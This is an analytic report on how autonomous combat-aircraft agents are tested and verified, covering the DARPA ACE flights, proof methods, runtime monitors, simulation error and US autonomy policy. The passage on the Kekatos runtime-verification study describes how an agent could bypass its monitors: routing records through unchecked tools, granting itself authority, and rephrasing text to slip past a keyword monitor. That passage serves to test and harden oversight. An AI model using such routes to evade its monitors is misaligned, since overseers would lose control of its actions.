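Such speed helps development but makes the evidence harder to interpret, because early flights tested software that the team later changed. Before approving the final version, an evaluator would want to know how many flights it had made and which earlier tests the team had repeated after each change. The official accounts do not include this information.

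### What the team checked

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* quotes a Department of Defense update that lists the requirements but gives no limits for them. The explanations in the table therefore follow ordinary usage.

| Requirement | What it asks of the aircraft | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Flight envelope protection | Stay within the speeds, altitudes and loads that the aircraft can handle | The aircraft's own flight data |
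| Air and ground collision avoidance | Keep clear of other aircraft and terrain | All aircraft positions and a terrain map |
| Combat training rules | Follow the safety and conduct rules for practice combat | Depends on the rule |
| Weapons engagement zones | Respect the space in which a weapon can hit, or in which crews may use it | Positions, boundaries and a model of the weapon |
| Clear avenues of fire | Shoot only when nobody else is in the way | The positions of everyone near the line of fire |

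The update classes the first two as safety requirements and the others as ethical requirements. An analyst could write many of them as "always" formulas. If d is the distance to the other aircraft and m is the minimum the rules allow, the collision rule is G (d ≥ m), where G means "always". An agent cannot make up for a near collision by shooting down its opponent, as it could if a weighted sum combined safety and winning into one score.

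The training rules also gave the team a standard that the agents' developers had not written. Human pilots already have to follow these rules, so a developer cannot relax one because it is hard for an agent to follow. By contrast, the JSAF team had to infer one commander's idea of air superiority from his verdicts on 24 missions, and Toubman used existing scripts as his benchmark.

Training rules protect people in practice combat, where the opponent is a colleague. In a war, an agent could obey all of them and still attack the wrong aircraft or abandon the strike aircraft it was meant to escort. The rules were also written for people, so they may not cover errors that only software would make.

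### The claim of no violations

The US Air Force Test Pilot School conducted the flights with DARPA. The Debrief's *ACE Program* quotes Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, as saying that "there were no violations of the training rules" in the test campaign. He also said the X-62A's safety features allowed the team to take more technical risk.

Outsiders have little information to check this with. The official accounts give the number of flights, the amount of changed software and the closest distance between the aircraft, but not the individual rules, the number of engagements or how close the agents came to breaking each rule. A distance of 2,000 feet would be more informative next to the permitted minimum, because the difference between the two is the robustness of the collision formula.

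Defense One (2024) says two safety pilots were aboard. They could disengage the AI independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. A pilot who takes over a second before the aircraft gets too close prevents a violation, so a record of no violations and no takeovers is much stronger than a record of no violations alone. The published statement covers takeovers only during the dogfights, not the rest of the campaign.

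A safety pilot's decision not to intervene shows only that this expert thought the flight looked safe enough to continue. The pilot could still think the agent's tactics were poor.

Automatic protection can keep an aircraft within the rules even when the agent's commands would break them. For example, an agent might command a dive through the lowest permitted altitude, and separate software might level the aircraft just in time. Judging the agent and the software together is reasonable if the agent will always fly with the same protection. If a developer wants to move the agent to another aircraft, the evaluator also needs a record of what the agent commanded.

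Twenty-one flights are too few to find uncommon faults. Even if the software had never changed, a fault with an independent one-in-ten chance of occurring on each flight would have had an 11% chance of never appearing.

The team kept the results of the dogfights secret. Hefron cited classification, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and told reporters that asking who had won missed the nuance of the testing. He said the purpose was to show a way to test such agents safely. In December 2023, after a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed fighters, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", according to DefenseScoop. This is the closest thing to a public result, but it is unclear whether he meant the flights or simulations.

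Counting rule violations separately from wins is sensible, but with the wins withheld, readers can't tell how much following the rules affected the agents' ability to win. An agent that fled from every opponent could also have no violations. An evaluator with access to the classified results should look at both measures without combining them into one score.

ACE also measured test pilots' physiological responses as they flew in L-29 jet trainers, looking for clues about whether they trusted an agent to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle. These measurements could help predict whether crews will use the software. They cannot replace the rule checks, because a pilot may stay calm simply because they haven't noticed an agent's mistake.

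### What still came from simulation

Hefron said the December 2022 flights had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he considered normal. DARPA's account does not describe the differences. They might have concerned how the jet responded to the controls, how quickly the software reacted or how well the tactics worked, and each would require a different correction to the simulator.

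Search (2025), an Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the agents on the X-62A received their opponent's state directly, as perhaps fewer than 100 numbers, instead of having to find the opponent with sensors. Real sensors can produce megabits of data per second, and their data can be wrong. Radar warning receivers raise false alarms, infrared cameras can lose an aircraft against the sky, and navigation drifts when satellite signals disappear. Valpiani also told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the X-62A agents had "perfect" information.

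The flights therefore tested whether the agents could control a real jet, but not whether they could work out what was around them. An agent that receives its opponent's exact state has no opportunity to mistake an airliner for a fighter, so the agents' clean record doesn't show whether they would avoid the error in variant M of the JSAF strike, in which the force shot down a non-military jet.

Search also describes the steps before a flight. Teams tested their agents in software, then with the real hardware connected to a simulation, and also used constructive modelling. All teams had to use the same inputs, controls and task, which makes the agents easier to compare. However, any gap in the common set-up affects every team's results.

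### From one opponent to many aircraft

Some rules are almost impossible to break in a one-on-one fight. For example, when the only other aircraft nearby is the target, there is no friendly aircraft that could be in the line of fire. Once an agent has a wingman, it has to know where the wingman is before each shot.

Collision avoidance also becomes harder as the number of aircraft grows, because every pair must stay apart. Two aircraft form one pair, eight form 28, and the 36 aircraft in the largest JSAF scenarios formed 630. Most of those pairs are far apart at any moment, but an agent that turns away from one aircraft may turn towards another.

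A large force also brings duties that do not exist in a duel, such as staying with the strikers or leaving on a "Millertime" call. An agent's record in duels gives no evidence of whether it would carry them out.

DARPA's follow-on programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), is meant to deal with some of these problems. DARPA's *AIR* describes the programme's goal as autonomy for multi-aircraft BVR combat, first on crewed F-16s and later on an uncrewed combat aircraft. It lists problems that earlier research avoided, including real sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and deception. One part of the programme develops fast models that represent uncertainty, and another develops algorithms for aircraft that must act together in real time.

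The models of uncertainty could help evaluators as well as agents, because a log of threat estimates would show what information the agent had when it made a decision.

In 2025, Search described the live flights as still planned. They began in 2026 on F-16s that a joint project called VENOM had fitted with equipment for AI control. Stassis (2026) reports in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* that the modified jets first flew in June at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and that an AI agent took control in flight a month later. The pilot handled take-off and landing and monitored the agent in between. DARPA (2026) says that a switch moves the aircraft between human and AI control, and that the added equipment leaves the jet's core software unchanged.

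Valpiani, who had become AIR's programme manager, said the agents would use the same sensors and communications as other operational aircraft and would have the same gaps in their knowledge as human pilots. He described a sequence of tests to Aerospace America:

1. Basic dogfighting manoeuvres.
2. One against one, at increasing distances, until the aircraft are beyond visual range.
3. Two against two, which adds communication, keeping clear of a wingman, sharing out targets and following the training rules as a team.
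4. Four against four, which a new human pilot may need one to two years to master.

Electronic warfare and simulated missiles will be added at some point. DARPA has invested more than $132 million in AIR but declined to name the contractors that developed the agents. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* still described combat beyond visual range as the next step, so the public record contains a test plan for several aircraft but no results.

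Even a four-against-four engagement would involve fewer than half as many friendly aircraft as the JSAF strike, and the published plan mentions no strikers, assigned target or time-on-target window. Such an engagement would still allow the first live tests of whether an agent identifies its targets correctly and protects its own side.

### What has been proved

According to the Department of Defense update, the ACE team trained and tested the agents "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". This means the team looked for violations but had no proof that the agents would never commit one. Proofs exist for related systems, including software that has flown on the X-62A.

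*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes Guardrails, a program that sits between a pilot and the aircraft's controls. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a safety limit and a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. At each moment, it predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the backup manoeuvre began immediately and finds the smallest safety margin along that path.

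Suppose the lowest permitted altitude is 5,000 feet, and a jet is diving through 7,000 feet. If the backup manoeuvre would bring it level at 5,400 feet, the margin is 400 feet, not 2,000. As the margin shrinks, Guardrails gradually replaces the pilot's command with the backup command. A setting of 0 uses only the pilot's command, 1 uses only the backup command, and values in between mix the two.

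The calculation resembles the robustness of an "always" formula, but Guardrails uses a prediction to prevent a violation instead of grading a completed flight.

The proof assumes a small set of states, such as steady level flight, in which the backup manoeuvre can keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If the aircraft can reach that set without crossing a limit, its current state is also safe. A controller can therefore always keep a safe aircraft safe, but only if the model describes the aircraft correctly, so flight tests are still needed to check the model.

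In five flights on the X-62A, Singletary and colleagues ran 14 test scenarios with a human pilot. Guardrails kept the aircraft within its limits on load, altitude and location every time, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Those attempts make the flights better evidence about the protection than flights in which nobody tests the limits. The method can also supervise an AI agent, but these flights did not include one. The proof does not cover whether a pilot or agent has chosen the right target.

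Fuzzy-tree controllers make it possible to prove properties of the decisions themselves. Each controller consists of small tables of rules written in words, such as "if the target's health is very low and nobody else is attacking it, the priority is very high". "Fuzzy" means that a value can belong partly to "low" and partly to "very low". A genetic algorithm tunes the tables by repeatedly combining and changing the best-performing versions. Because the tables are small and readable, a model checker can search all their possible inputs.

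In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game*, Ernest, Arnett and Phillips (2023) tried this on a battle in the computer game StarCraft 2. Their controller commanded six marines, a medical aircraft and a tank against 16 alien attackers. After training it on about 9,000 battles, they checked it against four rules.

| Rule | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Give very low priority to healing a healthy marine that is not under attack | Violated |
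| Give very low priority to a nearly dead target that another marine is already attacking | Proved |
| If a tank shot would also hit a friendly unit with low health, fire only if it would do very high damage to the enemy | Violated |
| Never fire a tank shot that would also hit a friendly unit | Violated |

The checker returned an example of each violation. In one, a marine with full health and no incoming damage received a healing priority of 0.3, although the rule required less than 0.25. The designers found the responsible table entry and changed its output from "low" to "very low". After they made similar corrections, the checker proved that the controller satisfied the other rules too.

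The proofs cover only the controller's outputs. Ernest and colleagues did not model the game's movement or damage, so they could prove that the tank would hold its fire in certain conditions but not that any marine would survive. In the demonstration of the strictest rule, the tank held its fire while attackers surrounded a marine, and the mission failed.

The formula for the rule about friendly units with low health covers only marines with between 15% and 40% of their health, so it does not protect a marine below 15%. In one demonstration, the tank killed such a marine with its own shot and still obeyed the rule. Model checking guaranteed that the controller matched the formula, but someone had to watch the battle to see that the formula allowed this.

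The paper also mentions Alpha, an earlier fuzzy-tree system that fought expert pilots in simulated BVR combat, but proves nothing about it. All three researchers worked for Thales, which sells the software they used. Their result supports the claim that properties of a small fuzzy-tree controller can be proved, but it does not establish that the ACE agents, or a fuzzy-tree controller for a large force, would obey their rules.

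### Checking sequences of events against written obligations

Runtime verification, in which a program checks each action during a mission, can be used when a proof isn't feasible. In October 2026, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues tested it in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* on simulated staff work in casualty evacuation, military supply and civil data handling. None of the tests involved air combat. The supervised software was meant to be a language model that requests actions such as planning a route or releasing a medical record.

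Each request becomes a typed event with a time, an actor, an action, its details and labels for its content. Three monitors compare these events with written obligations. The first checks where people, vehicles and records are or could go, the second checks order and deadlines, and the third checks what texts mean.

The monitors must work together because each step in a violation may look lawful on its own. In the main example, an agent obtains protective medical markings for an aircraft and plans a route across the front line. It then amends the cargo list, which mentions ammunition only in its free text. When the aircraft is about to cross the line, the system must combine the aircraft's location, the earlier grant of the markings and the meaning of the text to recognise that the flight is unlawful.

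For each of the two military settings, medical and supply, Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine sequences with a planted violation and nine lawful ones. They had designed the supply cases as copies of the medical ones, so it is unsurprising that the results were the same in both settings.

| What checked the requests | Violations that got through | Lawful sequences wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
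| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Two monitors | 33% to 56% | 0% |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, also refusing probable violations | 0% | 0% |
| A simpler check of each request on its own | 67% | 33% |

A perfect score on only nine violations is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 30%. The team therefore generated 400 more sequences per setting by varying distances, deadlines and other details. The full system made no errors on these either, which lowers the upper limit to about 2% for sequences of the same kinds. The generated cases also exposed a fault that the hand-written cases had not, in which an earlier version wrongly refused all 33 lawful requests of one type.

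In another test, a simple planner tried to deliver medical records as quickly as possible without knowing the rules. Without monitors, it broke the rules in 77% of 400 missions. With monitors, it never broke them, but it delivered 85% of the records instead of all of them. The 60 missions it abandoned had no lawful destination within reach, so failure was the correct result. A checker that counted only deliveries would have scored the planner higher without monitors.

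Kekatos and colleagues then looked for ways around their own system. Three tools could place a record somewhere without going through the location check. The agent could also grant itself the authority that an obligation required and act on it. The team closed these gaps by extending the check to those tools and recording who had issued each authority. But the team wrote both the obligations and the violations, so the results do not show how the system would handle violations devised by others. The text monitor looks only for words on a fixed list, so an agent could evade it by rephrasing.

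The record of who did what would be valuable in a large-force mission. An evaluator could require every weapon release to come within a set time after a clearance from someone other than the agent. Radio calls could also be treated as events, which would cover broken contracts, something the JSAF propositions did not do.

Stopping violations would be harder in the air than in staff work. When the system blocks the release of a medical record, the planner can simply try again. A fighter keeps moving after its software blocks a turn, perhaps towards another aircraft or a missile. An air-combat version would therefore need a safe alternative ready for every command it might block, like the backup manoeuvre in Guardrails.

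## How far simulated outcomes can be trusted: reversals, rare failures and model error

The formulas, ratings and monitors described so far take the simulated events as given. Even when they assess every event correctly, their results can mislead an evaluator, because a chance event in the simulation may have decided the mission, or the simulated missiles may behave unlike real ones.

In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a RAND study, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) found that giving one side more strength in a very simple combat model sometimes made its result worse. They call such outcomes non-monotonic. According to the 1997 journal version, few modellers claim to predict the result of a battle, but many claim that their models show which of two options is better. That more modest claim fails if extra combat power can turn a win into a loss.

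### How ten extra troops lose a battle

The RAND model has no aircraft, terrain or chance events. Two forces, Blue and Red, shrink at each time step according to two equations, which Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, sets out with the rest of the rules:

B(n+1) = B(n) − R(n)/2048

R(n+1) = R(n) − B(n)/512

Each Blue soldier is four times as effective as each Red one. Each side has five blocks of 300 reserves, and a block arrives 70 steps after the side calls for it. The decisions depend on the ratio of Red to Blue troops in the battle and on each side's remaining strength.

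| Decision | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a block | The ratio is at least 4, or Blue is below 80% of its initial strength | The ratio is at most 2.5, or Red is below 80% of its initial strength |
| Withdraw and lose | The ratio is at least 10, or Blue is below 70% of its initial strength | The ratio is at most 1.5, or Red is below 70% of its initial strength |

Working through these rules with 340 Blue troops gives a short example of a reversal.

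| Step | Red starts with 850 | Red starts with 860 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The ratio is 2.50, so Red calls for a block | The ratio is 2.53, so Red does not call |
| 70 | Red's block arrives, making it 1,105 Red against 312 Blue | 815 Red against 311 Blue |
| 146 | Blue falls below 80% and calls for a block | |
| 173 | | Blue falls below 80% and calls for a block |
| 212 | Blue falls below 70% and withdraws, four steps before its block is due | |
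| 243 | | Blue's block arrives, making it 721 Red against 547 Blue. The ratio is 1.32, so Red withdraws |
| Winner | Red | Blue |

The ten extra soldiers cost Red the battle because they lifted it just above the level at which it would have called for help.

Vinyard mapped the winner for 69,451 combinations of starting strengths. With 900 Blue troops, Red loses until it has about 2,800 troops and wins from there on, but with 450 Blue troops, the winner changes back and forth many times as Red grows from 700 to 1,800. Dewar and colleagues relate such reversals to chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two battles have little in common. They also found that larger and more complex models can behave this way too.

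An air mission has many similar thresholds. In the JSAF strike, for example, an escort that wins its first fight a little faster might reach its task-switching line sooner and meet a patrol it would otherwise have missed.

### Better rules or more randomness

Critics of the RAND study disagreed about how to remove the reversals, as Vinyard recounts. Louer, who had encountered the problem in 1971 while working on a US Army model, recommended varying the inputs and making the decision thresholds random. Allen, Gillogly and Dewar answered with an example in which random thresholds did not remove the reversals, and argued that such thresholds could make the reversals worse. Cooper replied that other constraints in that example had kept the random thresholds from having any effect.

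The battle above shows why randomness may make a reversal more gradual without removing it. Suppose the simulation draws Red's threshold for calling a block uniformly from within 5% of 2.5. Red then makes its early call in 50% of battles if it starts with 850 troops, but in only 38% if it starts with 860. If nothing else is random and Red can wait for only one block at a time, its chance of winning falls by the same amount.

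Cooper also criticised the rules. When he let each side count its reserves before deciding to withdraw, the reversals disappeared. This correction seems sensible, because without it the Red force of 860 withdraws with all 1,500 of its reserves unused. Huber and Tolk found that decision rules based on the mission largely removed the reversals.

The faulty rule behind a reversal may belong to the autonomous aircraft being judged or to a scripted enemy. If the aircraft's software abandons a strike with help on the way, the reversal has exposed a defect that the developers should fix. A reversal caused by an enemy's bad rule is little evidence about the aircraft. Better rules won't remove every reversal, because some thresholds are real, such as the fuel an aircraft needs to get home.

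Vinyard later tested randomness on a larger scale. He first checked 144 maps of the original model, each varying one pair of matching Blue and Red settings, and found reversals in 78. He then made different settings random and ran 1,000 battles for every point on the map. Making the attrition rates random reduced his measure of non-monotonicity by four orders of magnitude on average, but some combinations of random settings raised it by two orders of magnitude. Lucas (1997) had warned in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* that where randomness is added, and how much, can have substantial consequences.

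A smooth map isn't necessarily more accurate than a jagged one, though it is easier to read. An analyst should make a quantity random because it is uncertain, not to remove an awkward result.

By that test, simulations should usually model losses as random. Lucas returned to the subject in *The stochastic versus deterministic argument for combat simulations* (2000), subtitled "tales of when the average won't do". The loss limit in the JSAF strike is such a case. If each of the 18 aircraft has an independent 20% chance of being shot down, the average loss is 3.6 aircraft, within the 25% limit. A simulation that uses averages would therefore pass every mission. With random losses, the force loses five or more aircraft, and fails, in 28% of missions.

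### Comparing two versions of the software

One pair of simulated runs does not show that a new version of a behaviour is better than the old one. Suppose a developer changes the range at which an escort fires, runs the strike again, and sees a failed mission become a success. If the simulation has no chance events, the change did cause the success, but starting one aircraft 100 metres further north might have done so too. If the simulation has chance events, the new firing range may have had nothing to do with the success.

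The developer needs many pairs of runs, and each pair is more informative if both versions get the same random numbers. A simulation's random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed, so the developer can fly both versions with the same seed. Here is an invented test with 200 seeds.

| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
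| Old version succeeds | 136 | 4 |
| Old version fails | 14 | 46 |

The old version succeeds in 70% of runs and the new one in 75%. If these percentages came from two unrelated sets of 200 runs, the 95% interval for the difference would be −3.7 to +13.7 percentage points, so the new version might be worse. With matched seeds, most of the random variation cancels out, and the interval is +0.9 to +9.1 percentage points.

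The matching of random numbers between runs breaks down easily. If the new escort fires one extra missile, that missile uses the random number that would have gone to the next event, and every later event gets a different number too. Engineers can reduce this problem by giving each aircraft and missile its own sequence of random numbers, but the battle will still diverge once the enemy reacts to the extra shot.

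Matched seeds also leave the scenario unchanged, so the new version may be better only for this particular arrangement of aircraft. To find out, the developer has to vary the starting positions, the size of the enemy force, the arrival times and other conditions, and test both versions in every arrangement. The RAND results are a reason to include many small variations as well as a few large ones, because a reversal can occur between two neighbouring test cases and be missed.

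A counterfactual replay tests one decision in one situation. The analyst restores the simulation to the moment of the decision, changes only that decision, and runs each alternative forward many times. For an escort that left its strikers to chase a fighter, the analyst might run 200 continuations in which it chases and 200 in which it stays. If the strikers survive in 120 of the runs with the chase and 170 of those without it, the chase was probably a mistake in that situation, though chasing might still be a good habit elsewhere.

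The replay has to restore everything that affects what happens next, including the state of each script, missiles in flight and the random-number generator. Even rounding can matter, as Vinyard found by running a version of the RAND battle without withdrawals in ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 17 digits, and comparing it with more precise calculations. After 3,278 steps, the two force ratios differed by more than 1, enough to change who calls for reserves. With each digit fewer, the divergence came about 224 steps earlier. *Dynamical instability in combat models* also lists chaos in computation among the causes of instability.

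An analyst who restores a mission from a file with rounded positions may therefore see a different outcome without having changed any decision. A control replay with the original decision and random numbers would reveal this. If it doesn't reproduce the recorded mission, the analyst can't attribute differences in the other replays to the decision alone.

### What a clean record can establish

An evaluator hopes to see no grave failures, such as shooting down a civilian aircraft. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. With no failures in 24 runs, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%.

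| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A test that allows one failure needs 473 runs to show a failure rate below 1%. The team should choose the number of runs and the permitted failures before it starts. If it extends the test each time the software fails, bad software gets several chances to pass. If engineers repair the software after a failure, the count of runs should start again because the repaired software is a new version.

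The same kind of calculation applies to the judging program. The learned formulas for friendly losses agreed with the commander on 21 of 24 missions, or 87.5%. The exact 95% interval is 67.6% to 97.3%, so the program's true rate of disagreement with the commander could be anywhere from about one mission in three to almost none.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the 24 missions were mostly two runs each of 12 scripts. A second run of the same planted failure adds little evidence about whether the judge can recognise other kinds of failure.

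If 24 runs come in pairs, they count as about 24 / (1 + r) independent runs, where r measures how strongly the two results in a pair agree beyond chance. If r is 0.5, they count as 16. If r is 1, they count as 12, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate when no failures are seen rises from 11.7% to 22.1%. For a judge that is right on 10 of 12 independent missions, the 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 51.6% to 97.9%. This includes 62.5%, the score of the neural networks that gave every mission the same verdict on friendly losses.

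The failures in that data set were also deliberate, so the share of missions that failed reflects the designers' choices. To estimate how often a strike fails, the team would have to draw missions from a realistic mix.

### Searching for rare failures

Measuring how often a rare failure happens takes far more runs than putting a bound on how common it might be. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that plain sampling needs 10^(r+2) runs to estimate a probability of about 10^−r with an error of 10%. A failure that happens once in 10,000 missions would need about a million runs.

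The analysis library that Dantas and colleagues describe can end a batch of simulated missions once the chosen measures stabilise. This saves time when measuring common outcomes but could miss rare failures. A win rate might settle after a few hundred missions, long before the first mission in which a civilian aircraft is shot down.

*Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) studies failures in communication networks by splitting a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For an air mission, the steps might be that an airliner comes near the fight, an escort's radar picks it up, the software classifies it as hostile, and the escort fires. Suppose each step has a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous one has happened. The analyst runs many missions, saves the state of each one in which an airliner comes near, and starts the next batch from those states. Under ideal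 conditions, about 14,400 partial runs would give the same 10% error as a million complete ones.

Splitting works only if the analyst knows the path to the failure. If the steps include classifying an airliner as hostile, for example, splitting would miss a case where an escort fires at an enemy behind the airliner and hits the airliner instead.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. If an airliner is near the fight in one mission out of 1,000, the analyst can place one there in half of 10,000 runs. Each time the airliner is shot down then counts as 0.002 of a failure, because the situation is 500 times as common in the test as in reality. Twenty such shootdowns give an estimated rate of 20 × 0.002 / 10,000, or four in a million missions.

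*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) reports that researchers have used the method on aircraft collision avoidance and self-driving cars. The paper proposes an estimator whose error bounds hold for a finite number of samples. It also distinguishes verification, which aims at a formal certificate, from falsification, which looks for individual failures. Falsification is useful for finding faults, but ten failures found this way cannot show how often the aircraft would fail in ordinary missions. A search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them.

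The estimate of four in a million also depends on the assumption that an airliner comes near a fight in one mission in 1,000. If the right figure is one in 100, the failure rate is ten times as high, and more runs would not correct the estimate.

### Precise answers from a wrong model

Adding runs reduces sampling error, which arises because a limited number of runs may be unusually lucky or unlucky. Model error arises because the simulation differs from reality, so more runs do not reduce it.

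Suppose an enemy missile has a 20% chance of hitting each of two strikers in the simulation, but a 35% chance in reality. Both strikers survive in 64% of simulated missions and in 42% of real ones. After a million runs, the 95% interval extends less than 0.1 percentage points on either side of 64%, but the estimate is still about 22 percentage points too high.

Model error can also reverse a comparison. In a hypothetical simulation, the enemy detects every striker that approaches high and hits 30% of them, but detects only 70% of those that approach low and hits 60% of the ones it detects. The risk of being hit is 30% on the high approach and 42% on the low one, so flying high looks safer in the simulation. If the missiles really hit 50% of strikers at high altitude, flying low is safer. Running the simulation more times would make the analyst more confident in the worse choice, because every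 run uses the same wrong hit rate.

Errors in a missile model can spread to tools trained on its output. Dantas and colleagues list a study that used more than 50,000 simulated launches to train a neural network to estimate a missile's maximum launch range, partly to avoid further simulation. Such a network may reproduce the simulated range very accurately and still be wrong about the real missile if the missile model is wrong.

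Uncertainty about the enemy is harder to express as a number. An analyst can try hit rates between 20% and 50%, but there is no similar scale for an enemy's tactics. Evaluators usually use a set of scripted and learned opponents instead, which covers only the tactics that developers wrote or training produced. A range of results still shows the uncertainty better than a single percentage. If the new software beats the old one under every plausible missile and enemy model, the evaluator can trust that ranking more than either win rate.

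In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) separate uncertainty within a model from uncertainty about whether the model fits a new environment. Their work, sponsored by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, covers systems that steer by camera. Their model gives a range for each uncertain probability instead of a single value, and they calculate the lowest probability of safe behaviour those ranges allow. They then use data from a new environment to estimate the probability that it lies within the model's ranges.

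In an invented example, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs in every environment within the ranges, but the new environment has only a 60% chance of falling within them. The guaranteed probability of safety in the new environment is then only 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%. Running the simulation longer would not help. Data from the new environment might raise or lower the 60% figure.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic waypoint task and on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. They assume they know the vehicle's controls and how it moves, so the uncertainty lies in what the camera sees. In air combat, the enemy's decisions would be another source of uncertainty, and probably a larger one.

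### Checking a combat model against live data

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) reviews how civil aviation tests systems that warn pilots of an imminent collision. Mid-air collisions between jet transports now happen about once in 650 million flight hours. Demonstrating that rate through collision-free flying alone would take almost two billion hours, or about 26 years of the world's jet traffic, so developers depend on simulation.

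Katz and colleagues base their simulated encounters on nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. One statistical model draws the starting positions and speeds of two aircraft, and another determines how these change from moment to moment. Developers can generate as many encounters as they need, and the mix resembles real traffic. The researchers still consider flight tests essential, because a simulation may not capture the full complexity of real operations.

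People can also behave in ways that the software's designers did not expect. Simulation studies estimate that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on today's airliners, reduces the risk by a factor of about 62 if both aircraft carry it and the pilots follow its advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after the crew of one followed an air traffic controller's instructions, which conflicted with TCAS.

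Air combat has no comparable supply of radar tracks from fights against the enemy of interest, and that enemy will change its tactics once it sees what works. Live data can still confirm parts of a combat model. Engineers can compare an aircraft's simulated turn rate with its real one, or measure how far away a radar detects a known target. The X-62A flights provided this kind of evidence about flying a real jet and showed some differences from simulation.

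Missiles are harder to check because each test uses one up. If seven out of ten live shots hit, the 95% interval for the hit rate is 35% to 93%. In the example of the two approaches, flying high is safer only if missiles hit less than 42% of the time at high altitude, so seven hits in ten shots at that altitude would not settle which approach is safer. The tests also show only how the missile performs against the targets and countermeasures used in them.

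Comparing a simulation with a large live exercise may not test its missile model, because the missiles in the exercise are imaginary and a program or an umpire decides who has been hit. If the simulation reproduces the exercise's losses, it may simply make the same assumptions about missiles. The comparison is a better test of how the simulation models things that really happen in an exercise, such as whether aircraft arrive on time, keep their distance and respond to radio calls.

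Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. They work with robots that handle objects, and match each real trial with a simulation of the same situation. The corrected estimate is

success rate in the additional simulations + average of (real result − simulated result) over the matched trials

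If a robot succeeds in 60% of the real matched trials and 75% of their simulated copies, the correction is 60 − 75 = −15 percentage points. If it also succeeds in 80% of 1,000 additional simulations, the corrected estimate is 65%. The interval around this estimate accounts for the small number of real trials. In their experiments, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials for similar precision, which is a useful reduction but leaves most of the live testing in place. They also describe a case in which the simulation differed so much from reality that it gave no benefit.

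The method requires real trials drawn from the same range of situations that the evaluator wants to judge. A test team could, for example, match 30 practice flights with 30 simulations to estimate how often an aircraft keeps the required distance from its wingman. It couldn't estimate the chance of surviving a strike on a defended target this way, because that would take real trials with an enemy shooting back.

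## What United States policy asks of tests before an autonomous aircraft is accepted

Even after many simulated runs and some matching live flights, someone with the authority to do so must accept the aircraft. In the United States, the main rules for weapons that can choose their own targets are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. The directive sets conditions for designing, testing and approving these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit them.

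These conditions apply to armed systems on land, at sea and in the air, so they do not include loss limits, win rates or minimum distances. Someone has to work out what the conditions mean for a particular aircraft.

### The 2023 text and its pending replacement

The directive took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from 2012. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one publicly available.

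The policy is probably still in force, but the lack of a public replacement does not prove this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of Congress of any change within 30 days, so the committees could know of a new version before the public does. The department also does not publish every revision. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes new, unclassified targeting doctrine that the department approved in April 2026 without disclosing it.

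NSPM-11 does not specify which parts of the directive should change. It calls for rigorous testing and for reliable, controllable AI, but also for the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to warn Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of the danger of a rushed update and asked how he would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the House defence bill would also order an update, while the Senate's draft contains fuller rules of its own, though its final passage is uncertain.

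### When an escort needs senior approval

Under the 2023 text, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a particular model of aircraft does not.

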